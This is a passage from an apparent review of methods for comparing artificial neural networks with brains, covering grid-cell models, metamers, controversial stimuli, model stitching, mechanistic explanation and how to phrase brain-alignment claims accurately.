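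The model builders replied within months. In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2022), they argued that grids emerge robustly in the cases where their theory predicts them, and only in those. On this view, the thousands of networks without grids confirm the theory.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that the reply had shown robustness only for output widths from 11 to 13 cm, whereas they had tested widths from 8 to 20 cm. When they repeated their tests with 4,096 units, as in the reply, instead of 1,024, the grids were still sensitive to the width. The model builders had also released code that produced square lattices from plain bell-shaped outputs. That code relied on dropout, which switches off units at random during training. With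 less dropout, the lattices disappeared but the networks still navigated well.

Both sides agree that the form of the outputs is decisive for whether grids appear. The summary of the 2023 theory paper names centre-surround outputs as essential, although its highlights mention only path integration and nonnegative firing. Sorscher and colleagues also obtained hexagonal grids from a network that does no path integration, using the same outputs and a constraint against negative values. Their theory therefore explains why these networks develop grids, but it doesn't support the claim that path integration alone produces them.

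It could still explain the brain's grid cells if real place cells had the required form. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, using place-cell data from 320 recording sessions. They concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in the trained networks.

Path integration has since regained a role in the explanation. Dorrell and Whittington point out that models without it produce lattices in two orientations, 30 degrees apart, whereas all the lattices in a real module line up. Alignment helps with path integration because, if the lattices are shifted copies of each other, the active cell and the animal's next step determine which cell should fire next, wherever the animal is in the room. Adding path integration to the models aligns their grids. To produce several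 modules as well, the training objective has to reward separating positions that still have similar codes, rather than pushing apart those that are already distinct. The review concludes that grid cells are an accurate code for position that allows path integration within biological limits. This claim about the objective is better supported than the original one, since it rests on many models and on animal experiments.

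### The same units doing different work

Even a correct account of the objective does not establish which mechanism the brain uses. In the leading model of that mechanism, grid cells form a bump of activity on a sheet of cells. Other cells respond to a combination of grid position and direction of movement, and they move the bump by exciting grid cells shifted in that direction. Dorrell and Whittington report that such cells exist in the entorhinal cortex, and that connections estimated from the timing of their signals follow the predicted pattern.

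The trained networks seem to work differently. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, extended Sorscher's network to three rooms and then removed units to see which ones it needed. They identified 604 of its 4,096 units whose joint activity traced a torus, the surface of a doughnut, as activity in a rat's grid module does. But most of these 604 units were band cells, which respond along parallel stripes. Only 56 of the 604 toroidal units were also among the network's 604 most grid-like units, fewer than the 89 or so expected by chance.

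Removing the network's most grid-like units harmed navigation about as much as removing units at random. Removing 200 of the torus units broke up the torus, and the network lost almost all its ability to path integrate. In the mouse experiment, disrupting grid cells by deleting a receptor did impair path integration. The two interventions are not exactly equivalent, because deleting a receptor alters cells without removing them, but the results suggest that grid cells have different roles in the two systems.

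*Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration* assigns the network's grid units a larger role. In its analysis, velocity signals reach the band cells first, band and grid cells then carry out path integration together, and the grid cells output the location. Dorrell and Whittington nevertheless conclude that brains and standard trained networks use fundamentally different mechanisms for path integration, and they regard the discrepancy as unsolved. Path integration doesn't require grid cells, since a network described in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* does it without any.

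A brain-score did not reveal the difference. Aran Nayebi and colleagues reported in 2021 that such networks explained almost as much of the variance in mouse entorhinal recordings as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the networks' high dimensionality helped them score well, as it can in vision.

### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Removing units is rarely possible in people, but researchers can look for differences by choosing inputs more carefully. One method is to find changes that a network ignores and check whether people ignore them too. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started with random noise $x$ and adjusted it until one layer of the network responded as it did to a natural image $x_0$. They minimised

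$$\frac{\lVert f(x)-f(x_0)\rVert}{\lVert f(x_0)\rVert}$$

where $f$ gives the layer's activations. They call the result a model metamer, after the physically different lights that look the same colour to people. Every later layer also responds to the two images alike, so the network puts them in the same category.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. The first five networks had ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on a benchmark for predicting brain responses. For all five, people recognised metamers from early layers but did little better than chance (about 6%) on those from the last layers. Five networks trained on larger datasets gave similar results, as did two speech networks, for which listeners chose among 793 words. Changes to training or architecture made some metamers easier to recognise but did not eliminate the gap.

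A failure on this test shows that, by that layer, the network has discarded information that people need to recognise the object. A pass shows much less, because a system that copied its input would also pass. Such a system ignores nothing, so its only metamer is the original image. Feather and colleagues describe passing as a necessary condition for sharing human invariances and do not treat it as sufficient.

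The failures on late-layer metamers count against a shared mechanism, because two systems that worked through the same steps should agree even on strange images. They are weaker evidence about everyday images, since many of these metamers look like noise, which no visual system has to recognise in ordinary life.

Much of the mismatch is specific to each network. People tended to recognise the metamers that other networks could also recognise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that an image matched to the late layers of several convolutional networks at once can look natural, even though metamers of single networks remain unrecognisable. Matching several networks seems to remove features specific to each one and keep more of what the task requires.

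In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to encoding models. They fitted 80 image networks to two visual areas in each of eight people, which gave 1,280 models, and grouped the networks by design into 15 families. They then made 9,000 images, each of which left one family's predicted brain response almost unchanged, and checked how much the other families' predictions changed. On their scale, 0 means no change and −1 means a change as large as the average difference between two unrelated photographs. The average score was −0.087 within the family and −0.413 across families.

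Some advantage within the family is inevitable because the researchers optimised the images for that family. But the gap between families is large enough to show that models fitted to the same brain data can make different predictions about which image changes affect that brain's responses. Showing these images to people in a scanner could reveal which family's predictions are more accurate.

### Inputs on which models disagree

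Tal Golan, Kriegeskorte and a colleague designed an experiment of that kind in 2020, with human judgements in place of scans. For two networks that both recognise handwritten digits, they searched for an image that the first confidently called, say, a 3 and the second a 7. They call such images controversial stimuli. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two networks assign, the search in effect maximises

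$$\min\big(p_1(3\mid x),\ p_2(7\mid x)\big)$$

At least one network must then disagree with a person who sees only one digit. On ordinary digits, both networks might be right nearly every time, so the researcher couldn't tell which one is more like a person.

Networks that had learned what digits look like, and could generate them, predicted people's judgements better than networks that had learned only to label them. The result was similar for small photographs of objects. No network fully explained the human responses. In 2023 Golan and others tested nine language models the same way, using pairs of sentences where the models disagreed about which sentence was more likely. GPT-2 came closest to people's judgements but made clear mistakes.

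Losing such a contest is good evidence against a network as a model of human judgement, because the test targets a specific prediction. A network that wins has only been shown to do better than its rivals, and it may share errors with them that a search for disagreements between the networks will never find.

### Controlling a brain with a model

A more demanding test is to use a model to produce a brain response that nobody has observed. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo fitted an encoding model to sites in area V4 of macaques and used it to design images that should drive a chosen site as strongly as possible. The sites responded about 40% more strongly to these images than to natural ones. For most sites tested, the researchers could also raise the site's activity while keeping its neighbours' activity low.

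Greta Tuckute, Fedorenko and colleagues did something similar with language in 2024. They fitted an encoding model based on GPT2-XL to brain scans of five people reading 1,000 varied sentences. They then used the model to search a large collection of text for sentences that should strongly drive or suppress activity in the brain's language areas. In new participants, the driving sentences evoked responses about 86% higher than the original sentences, and the suppressing sentences about 98% lower.

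These results are stronger evidence than an ordinary brain-score because the designed or selected inputs lie at or beyond the edge of the data used to fit the model. They rule out the explanation that the model's success depends only on regularities in one set of pictures or sentences. When inputs chosen using a model fail to control a brain area's activity, the model is wrong somewhere about what drives that area.

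However, successful control does not identify the steps inside the model, because control depends on the relation between input and response, and many mechanisms can produce the same relation. Suppose two networks have final layers that differ only by a rotation. Regression can fit the same encoding model from either, and a researcher would design the same images with both, even if the earlier layers computed their features differently.

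### Joining two networks

With artificial networks, researchers can test directly whether one can use the other's representations. In model stitching, they take the early layers of network A and the late layers of network B, and train only a simple connecting layer $S$ between them:

$$\text{output}=B_{\text{late}}\big(S(A_{\text{early}}(x))\big)$$

If the joined network performs nearly as well as B, B's late layers can use the output of A's early layers. Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak used stitching in 2021 to argue that networks trained in different ways learn compatible representations. Unlike RSA, stitching tests whether later layers can use a representation, and it ignores differences that don't affect the task.

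In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025), Damian Smith, Harvey Mannering and Antonia Marcu showed that networks can be stitched together successfully even when they rely on very different information. This worked for networks with different biases, and even for networks trained on different tasks and kinds of data. Clusters of random noise also worked as input to the late layers of an image classifier.

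Suppose, for example, that in a set of pictures all the dogs are brown and all the cars are red. Network A responds only to colour and network B only to shape. The connecting layer can learn to turn A's response to brown into the pattern that B's late layers normally receive for a dog, and A's response to red into the pattern for a car. The joined network will then classify every picture correctly, though its two halves learned to use different features. Random clusters work for the same reason, provided that each cluster corresponds to one category.

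Successful stitching therefore shows that A's early layers separate the inputs in a way that the connecting layer can translate for B, but not which feature separates them. In the example, testing the joined network on red dogs would expose the difference. A failure also needs a follow-up test, because A may lack the needed information or hold it in a form that a simple connecting layer cannot extract.

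### The dispute over mechanistic explanation

All these tests assume that a network could in principle have the same mechanism as a brain, although it contains no cells, chemistry or blood supply. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins defend this assumption. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, what they do and how their organisation produces the behaviour.
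2. It may leave out detail, as neuroscientists do when they describe a cell by its firing rate, provided that the description is complete enough to run, from input to behaviour.
3. Two animals of one species share a mechanism even though their cells do not match one to one. The kind of mapping that relates their brains is therefore also the right standard for relating a model to a brain.
4. Some neural networks can meet this standard.
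5. Such networks describe the brain's mechanism at that level of detail.

The philosopher Bojana Grujičić denies that the usual evidence establishes the fourth step. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024), she argues that different similarity measures match different aspects of a network to the brain, and that nothing in the method shows which aspect matters for recognising objects. A good score therefore cannot show that the network describes how the brain actually recognises objects. She adds that these networks are too idealised to count even as explanations of how the brain might do it.

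Cao and Yamins can answer the first objection because their third step uses comparisons between animals to choose the mapping. Thobani and colleagues put this proposal into practice with their inter-animal maps, which make the choice of measure less arbitrary. But a standard based on animals shows only how systems with the same mechanism score. Researchers also need to know how often systems with different mechanisms would meet that standard, just as a match between species is weak evidence of common descent if separate origins would often produce it. This is a practical concern, because the navigation networks scored almost as well as other mice did.

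Whether two systems share a mechanism depends just as much on the level of description. The trained networks and the rat may well share one if it is described abstractly, as storing position on a torus of activity and updating it with velocity. They apparently do not if the description specifies that grid cells form the torus and that direction-sensitive cells shift the activity along it. Cao and Yamins can accept both statements. But the abstract description does not support the conclusion that the network explains grid cells, because it does not mention them.

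Defenders of networks can also appeal to the contravariance principle and argue that path integration in an empty room is so easy that it has more than one solution. Schaeffer and colleagues partly agree. They expect any system that finds ripe apples in colour photographs to represent round red objects in some way, but they don't expect its individual units to match a brain's without further constraints.

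*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, 2022) argues that good predictions on collections of photographs do not show which features produce them. The RSA confound experiments later supported this concern. The paper also argues that object-recognition networks account for almost none of the findings of experimental psychology, and that researchers should judge models by experiments that vary one factor at a time to test a hypothesis, such as whether recognition depends on shape.

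Golan, Kriegeskorte, Kietzmann and others replied that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, so the failure of some networks does not refute the approach. That is a good defence of building networks, but it offers less support to any particular network, whose failures and successes are evidence only about the hypothesis it expresses. Bowers and colleagues' demand for controlled experiments is also compatible with Cao and Yamins's position. A network could in principle be a mechanistic explanation, and researchers can test whether it is one by using metamers and controversial stimuli and by removing units.

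### When two networks share an interpretation

The philosophical arguments leave open the technical problem of defining exactly when two networks use the same method. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a definition in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. An interpretation, in their terms, is a readable account of a network's method, such as "sort the list, then compare", and an implementation is any network that fits the account. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

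Their test does not require anyone to know the interpretations. For each of two networks, a researcher makes variants by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task. The researcher then checks whether a network's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Each round makes this comparison once from each side. If $s$ counts how often the network's own variant is closer over $n$ rounds, then

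$$\text{congruity}=1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

If the networks are interchangeable, a variant wins half of the $2n$ comparisons, so $s=n$ and congruity is 1. If variants always win, $s=2n$ and congruity is 0. If variants win 120 of the 200 comparisons in 100 rounds, congruity is 0.8.

Sun and Toneva tested this on checking a list of ten numbers. They wrote six methods by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same method, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. The measure therefore detected differences in method among networks that all gave the right answer at least 96% of the time.

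Sun and Toneva also compared language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models solve this task with one set of internal components and Pythia models with another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with those studies. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva do not know why.

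They also proved limits on what similar representations imply. Let $d_{\text{repr}}$ be the error when linear maps predict each network's representations from the other's, and $d_{\text{interp}}$ the distance between the two sets of implementations. Under certain assumptions,

$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}}-e_1}{L+1}\ \le\ d_{\text{interp}}\ \le\ \kappa_1+\kappa_2+d_{\text{repr}}+e_2$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the combined approximation errors, and $L$ measures how much a small change in the network's components can alter its representations. Each $\kappa$ is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation, so it grows as the interpretation becomes more abstract.

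Suppose $d_{\text{repr}}$ and $e_2$ are both 0.1. If each $\kappa$ is 0.05, the interpretations can be at most 0.3 apart, so the similarity between the representations is informative. If each $\kappa$ is 2, the limit is 4.2, which rules out very little. Similar representations therefore support a claim about a shared method only when the method is described specifically enough that its implementations resemble each other. The description "It keeps track of position" is too abstract, because networks with and without grid cells both fit it.

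The test may be biased because a variant of GPT-2 keeps GPT-2's important components, which may make it closer to the original than an independently trained network that uses the same method. This could lower congruity between equivalent networks, although the high scores among Pythia models of different sizes suggest that the effect is not overwhelming. For the language models, Sun and Toneva also relied on earlier analyses to identify which components they could safely alter. No comparable list exists for a human brain, and making the variants would mean altering parts of the brain while the person performs the task.

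## How to state what a comparison has shown

Researchers can rarely alter a human brain as freely as they alter a network, so most comparisons do not show a shared mechanism. Many still support a weaker claim, and an accurate report states only that claim.

### Seven claims and the evidence for them

| Claim | Evidence it needs | A result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence: the two systems' responses are statistically related | A score above that of shuffled data and simple features, which recurs in new recordings | Shuffled data or simple features score as high |
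| Shared geometry: both systems arrange the inputs similarly | A high RSA or CKA score that persists within categories and after the researcher separates confounded features | On such inputs, the score falls to that of an untrained network |
| Matched axes: single units correspond | One-to-one matching that beats the same matching after random rotations | Randomly rotated units match as well |
| Common origin: both systems inherited the trait | Position, development and intermediate species; for two models, training records or weights | The last common ancestor lacked the trait |
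| Same content: matched patterns represent the same things | A link from each pattern to the same things in the world, and evidence that each system uses the pattern | The patterns follow different features once those features come apart |
| Same mechanism: both systems produce the behaviour in the same way | Parts with the same roles and organisation, at a stated level of detail, and interventions with the same effects | Removing the supposed counterparts has different effects |
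| High brain-score: the model predicts recordings well | Accurate predictions of recordings kept apart from the fit, relative to a sound noise ceiling | The score collapses when neighbouring recordings no longer fall on both sides of the split |

A claim further down the table does not imply the ones above it. A human arm and a whale's flipper, for example, have a common origin but different functions. Evidence against one claim can also leave another unaffected, as when two systems share their geometry but not their axes.

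A model can get a high brain-score and still be implausible as a mechanism. Han and colleagues' 2023 work on system identification cites a comparison of models that predict how cells in the inferior temporal cortex respond to faces. A 2D morphable model, which describes each face by how its shape and texture differ from an average face, predicted the responses best. But it first has to find matching points on all the faces, an operation with no apparent counterpart in neurons and synapses.

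### A model sentence

The following sentence, with invented numbers, includes what a reader needs in order to interpret a score:

> For 900 photographs of single objects, the distances between responses in layer 12 of network N correlate at 0.45 with those between responses in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques. The correlation is 0.15 for an untrained copy of N, and the noise ceiling is 0.60. The comparison used RSA with Euclidean distances, which ignores rotations of the units, and had no fitted weights. The study did not test other kinds of image or other animals.

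Each part of the sentence prevents a misreading. It includes the kind of photograph because another set could give a different score, as the vowel experiments showed. Because the measure ignores rotations, the score is no reason to expect single units to match. The untrained copy shows how much of the score comes without learning. If the researchers had fitted a map, the sentence would also need to include how much freedom the map had.

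Mehta and Bonner give most of this information for their coarsely trained networks. They specify the distance and the correlation, and say that their RSA fits no parameters to the biological data. They also chose the best layer for each brain region on one set of images and reported its score on another. Using separate images matters because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 50 layers all had a true score of 0.30 and each measurement had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest measured score would be about 0.345.

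Mehta and Bonner computed confidence intervals by resampling the images 1,000 times while keeping the participants and the trained networks fixed. The intervals therefore indicate how much the scores might change with other images of the same kind, but not with other people or newly trained networks.

Scores based on behaviour need a noise ceiling too. People often disagree about which of three objects is the odd one out, which limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) puts the highest achievable accuracy at 67.22% for one large set of these choices. Guessing gives 33.3%, so a model that agrees with people 60% of the time has covered 79% of the distance between guessing and the ceiling, although 60% alone looks mediocre.

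Words such as "brain-like" and "aligned" can't replace the name of the measure, because a model can be "aligned" on one measure and not on another. Ahlert and colleagues analysed up to 241 models on 50 measures of alignment and found low agreement between neural and behavioural scores.

### Two proposals for stricter inference

Jia tries to solve this problem by defining the words. "Correspondence" covers any reproducible statistical association between a model and neural measurements, even one useful only for prediction. "Alignment" requires an association that passes all four of Jia's L-PACT tests, which no language model passed.

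Jia's supplement also lists six claims that the results do not support:

- positive structural alignment
- a shared neural mechanism
- brain-like computation
- homologous mechanisms
- that language models reproduce the "language brain"
- that brain alignment is confirmed

For homologous mechanisms, the reason given is that the claim is "out of scope and not supported by the available evidence". "Out of scope" is the more important part, because none of the four tests concerns descent, so passing them all would be no evidence of homology. Nor would it establish a shared neural mechanism, because the third test removes information from the model's features and leaves the brain unchanged.

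Other researchers use "alignment" much more broadly than these definitions allow. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), a survey of several fields, applies the word to early findings that layers of image networks match areas of the macaque visual system and that language models match the brain activity of people reading a story. A reader used to this meaning could think Jia's negative result means that language models don't predict brain activity at all. Until researchers agree on a definition, writers should define "alignment" when they use it, or name the measure instead.

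In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) focus on the steps between an observation and a claim about mechanism. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. They start from the rule that every conclusion depends on how the researcher made the measurement. They then add five principles and use findings from neuroscience and artificial networks to show why each is necessary.

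| Evidence | Conclusion that does not yet follow | A case where it would have been wrong or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Single cells respond selectively | Single cells are the right level of explanation | In the prefrontal cortex, task information remained readable from the population after researchers excluded the selective cells |
| A decoder can read some information from a system | The system uses that information | Object category is readable from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise |
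| Altering a part changes the behaviour | The part normally performs that behaviour | Briefly silencing a song area in zebra finches disrupts their singing, but after permanent damage the song recovers |
| Each part has a known role | The parts depend on each other in a particular way | In mice preparing a movement, activity recovered after researchers silenced one side of a motor area, but not during the delay after they silenced both |
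| Certain components carry out a task in one network | Those components are essential to the method | As language models trained or grew, the method for a task stayed fairly constant while the components changed |

Silencing a unit in a network and silencing an area in a brain may disrupt the same behaviour for different reasons. In the finch example, the sudden silencing also disturbed circuits further along the pathway. Researchers can test a proposed role by predicting which later signals should change and which should not, then checking both.

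Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a model first as "a source of hypotheses" about the world, because the model may not work like the system that produced its training data. Testing those hypotheses requires evidence from outside the model. Hu and colleagues don't specify how much evidence is enough, whereas Jia gives an explicit rule for passing and failing. But their principles apply to a wider range of methods and can be used to identify which experiment is missing when a result is insufficient.

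### Did a study show that AI thinks like people?

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* illustrates how a headline can go further than the data. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about 1,854 natural objects from two models. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, these were ChatGPT-3.5, which works with text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in June 2025.

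To summarise the choices, the researchers used a method called sparse positive similarity embedding. It gives each object $i$ a list of weights $x_i$, none of them negative and most of them near zero, and treats the inner product of two lists as the similarity of the two objects. For objects $i$, $j$ and $k$, the usual form of the model is

$$P(k\text{ is the odd one out})=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}$$

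If the three inner products are 2, 1 and 0, in that order, $k$ is the odd one out 67% of the time. An algorithm adjusts the weights until the predicted choices fit the real ones. This produced 66 dimensions for each model, including one for animals and one for fine-grained patterns. The dimensions resembled those derived from human choices and matched activity in brain areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies or scenes.

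These "representations" therefore summarize the models' answers, not their internal activity. The particular dimensions also depend on the method. Rotating all the lists of weights together would not change any predicted choice, so the preference for few, positive weights is what selects one set of axes. The researchers applied that preference to people and models alike. The dimensions are good evidence that people and models judge similarity in comparable ways, but not that the models contain 66 matching axes.

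Du and colleagues were partly careful. Their abstract describes the models' representations as "not identical to those in the human" but sharing "fundamental commonalities". The word "think" came from the press, in Bela's *South China Morning Post* story *Chinese scientists find first evidence that AI could think like a human*. On the Chinese news site Huanqiu, 青山 (2025) wrote that language models contain a human-like understanding of real-world concepts. The same article says that people tended to combine visual features with meaning, while the models relied more on semantic labels, which is a reason for caution. The Chinese Academy of Sciences kept closer to the original title in *Multimodal LLMs Can Develop Human-like Object Concept Representations* (2025).

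A more accurate headline would be "Two AI models judge which objects are alike in ways that resemble human judgements". The first paragraph could add that the researchers derived the dimensions behind the models' judgements from their answers, and that these dimensions also match activity in some visual areas of the brain.

The headline should also not generalise to all language models. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) also used judgements about three items, and its title suggests nearly the opposite. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, but neither title names them.

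### Does a language model have a "language network"?

The human brain's language network is a set of regions, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. Damage confined to these regions impairs language but can leave arithmetic and reasoning largely intact. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the test neuroscientists use to find this network to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, ranked its units by how much more active they were for sentences, and defined the top-ranked units as the model's "language network".

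Every model has such a network by this definition, because every list has a top 1%, so the informative results are the ones that came afterwards. In ten models, disabling the top-ranked 0.125% of all units clearly lowered scores on tests of grammar and language understanding, while disabling the same number of random units had little effect. The selected units also responded to new sentences, scrambled words and nonsense sentences in a pattern like that of the human regions, and small sets of them predicted brain activity better than random units did.

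These findings justify the comparison with the brain, but the borrowed name suggests more than the study tested. The units in the list need not be connected to each other, and they are spread over many layers. The original definition also doesn't require any particular unit to match a particular brain region. AlKhamissi and colleagues also use a better name, "language-selective units", which describes how they chose the units.

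Their university's publicity claimed more than the paper did. EPFL's *New preprint* (2025) announces units "mirroring the brain's language, theory of mind, and multiple demand networks". The theory of mind network supports reasoning about other people's thoughts, and the multiple demand network supports demanding tasks such as mathematics. But of the ten models tested this way, only four had specialised units for social reasoning and only three had them for demanding tasks. In EPFL's *A step towards understanding machine intelligence the human way* (2025), Martin Schrimpf compares the disabled models to people whose language suffers after a stroke while other abilities survive. He adds that the model could probably still do everything else well, though "we didn't test this".

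The statement could read: "In ten language models, disabling the units that respond most selectively to sentences damages language performance far more than disabling random units." Researchers need further controls to claim that selectivity identifies the units that matter. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) tests 16 models, comparing selected units with random units and with those least active during the task. If disabling the least active units did as much damage, selectivity would be a poor guide to function.

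*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) gives an example of stating a claim together with its limit. It argues that language models contain enough information to predict responses in the human language network, which indicates "at least some correspondence", but it explicitly does not claim that the correspondence is one-to-one.

### Does a language model's organisation mirror the brain's?

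In August 2026, Han, Andreas and colleagues published a stronger version of the comparison in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They report that language models develop "a modular architecture that mirrors the human brain". They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning.

For each problem, such as 86 + 15, they made a slightly altered version with a different answer, such as 86 + 16. They then estimated the importance of each neuron $i$ as

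$$a_i=\left(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{altered}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activity and $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the other one. A neuron scores highly if its activity differs between the two versions and the answer is sensitive to that activity. Among the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task, the average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

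The researchers then replaced the activity of one task's most important neurons with their activity on the altered problem and measured how much accuracy fell on other tasks.

| Neurons important for a task in | Fall in accuracy, other tasks in that domain | Fall in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | below 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
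| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is good evidence of specialisation inside the models. Disturbing the language neurons barely affected other tasks, which is also relevant to Schrimpf's untested remark, though these researchers selected neurons by a different method. Shared vocabulary does not fully explain the overlap, because the overlap carried information beyond the prompts' similarity in meaning. GPT-2, an older model that could not solve the reasoning tasks, separated language from reasoning but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

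The study contains no brain recordings. Han, Andreas and colleagues assigned the tasks to domains according to what neuroscientists know about each brain network. They acknowledge in their supplement that many tasks "have not been directly tested against neural responses" and describe the assignments as well-motivated hypotheses. The "mirror" is therefore a match between neuron overlaps in the models and a classification drawn from brain research.

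The wording that fits these data is "In six language models, tasks within each of four domains share more of their important neurons than tasks from different domains do. The domains follow a proposed division of labour in the human brain."

The researchers claim convergence rather than common descent, and suggest that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems. But people wrote the models' training text, so the models are not fully independent of human cognition. The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that specialisation in general does not require a penalty for using more neurons. Some neuroscientists have suggested that brains specialise because using fewer active neurons saves energy, but language models specialise even though training does not penalise them for using more. This conclusion does not require the models' organisation to match the brain's in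 detail.

### Overstated titles and missing limits

Even when a paper states the necessary limits, putting them in a supplement has little effect on people who read only the title or abstract. The abstract of the paper by Han, Andreas and colleagues reports a match with the human brain, while the warning about untested tasks appears in the supplement's description of the datasets. Later papers can also drop limits when they repeat a finding. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) states that brains and artificial networks have privileged axes that "converge across systems". The original evidence, however, came from particular brain systems and networks for images and sounds, and later work found only a small effect in language models.

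Cautious verbs such as "may" and "could" make a claim less certain without changing what it is about. The AlphaGalileo press release *How Your Brain Understands Language May Be More Like AI* describes recordings from people listening to a story, in which deeper layers of language models matched later brain responses. The finding concerns the order of layers and responses, but the title is still a claim about understanding. The phrase "could think like a human" has the same fault.

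A title can state a finding's main limit without becoming vague. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared about 4,400 word concepts between people and models. Its title states where the match holds and where it fails, so a journalist shortening it would have to remove the limit deliberately.

### Low scores and claims of difference

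People also often exaggerate the differences between artificial networks and brains. The headline *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) overstates real differences. Brain cells are far more varied than artificial units, for example, and chemicals that spread through the brain change how whole circuits behave. These differences are evidence against a shared mechanism at the level of cells, but not against a shared geometry. In the same article, Jenelle Feather says that today's networks are significantly more similar to parts of a real brain than any earlier models were.

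A low similarity score does not establish a difference either. It may result from noisy recordings, the wrong layer or features mixed within single units. Suppose that a model's RSA with one person's brain is 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.25, and that two people's brains typically reach 0.20. The data are compatible with both no similarity and the typical human level. To claim a difference, a researcher needs an interval that excludes the human level and a check that the same method detects similarity where it is known to exist. In Jia's study, one person's podcast recordings failed the relational test against another's, but this does not show that the two people process language in fundamentally different ways.

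Jia's labels are useful because they separate results that a control explains from those with too few recordings or no valid ceiling. Describing all of these as "no alignment" loses that information. Failure at one level also doesn't rule out success at another. Feather and colleagues point out that a model whose behaviour differs from people's might still have a good representation for an intermediate stage of the brain.

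### Keeping useful clues

Strict rules can also discard real findings. Jia acknowledges that severe controls may remove some genuine language-related structure, and that requiring every test to succeed can cause partial evidence to be labeled negative. Jia therefore keeps the weaker results as reasons for further experiments but does not describe them with the stronger term.

In The Transmitter, Alex Williams gives an example from comparative anatomy of how a correlation can help scientists understand a mechanism. In the 1960s, scientists found that mammals with a thicker renal medulla, the inner region of the kidney, could produce more concentrated urine. Comparisons between desert species and others helped confirm and refine countercurrent multiplication, the explanation physiologists still accept. In this process, fluid flows in opposite directions through the two arms of a hairpin-shaped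 tube, which builds up a concentration of salt that draws water out of the urine. If scientists had refused to discuss the correlation until they had proved a mechanism, they would have lost important evidence for it.

The kidney comparison was informative partly because it covered many species with different needs for water and because the proposed mechanism predicted the pattern. A single high score between one network and one brain area has neither advantage. Researchers come closer to the kidney example when they compare many networks that differ in a known way and predict in advance how their match to the brain area should change.

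Researchers can also use a tentative parallel to predict something about the brain. Han, Andreas and colleagues suggest using language models to predict which brain network a new task will engage, then testing the prediction with a scanner. For instance, if a task relies on the same model neurons as social reasoning, people performing it should show activity in the theory of mind network. If the activity appears mainly in another network, the proposed parallel fails for that task.
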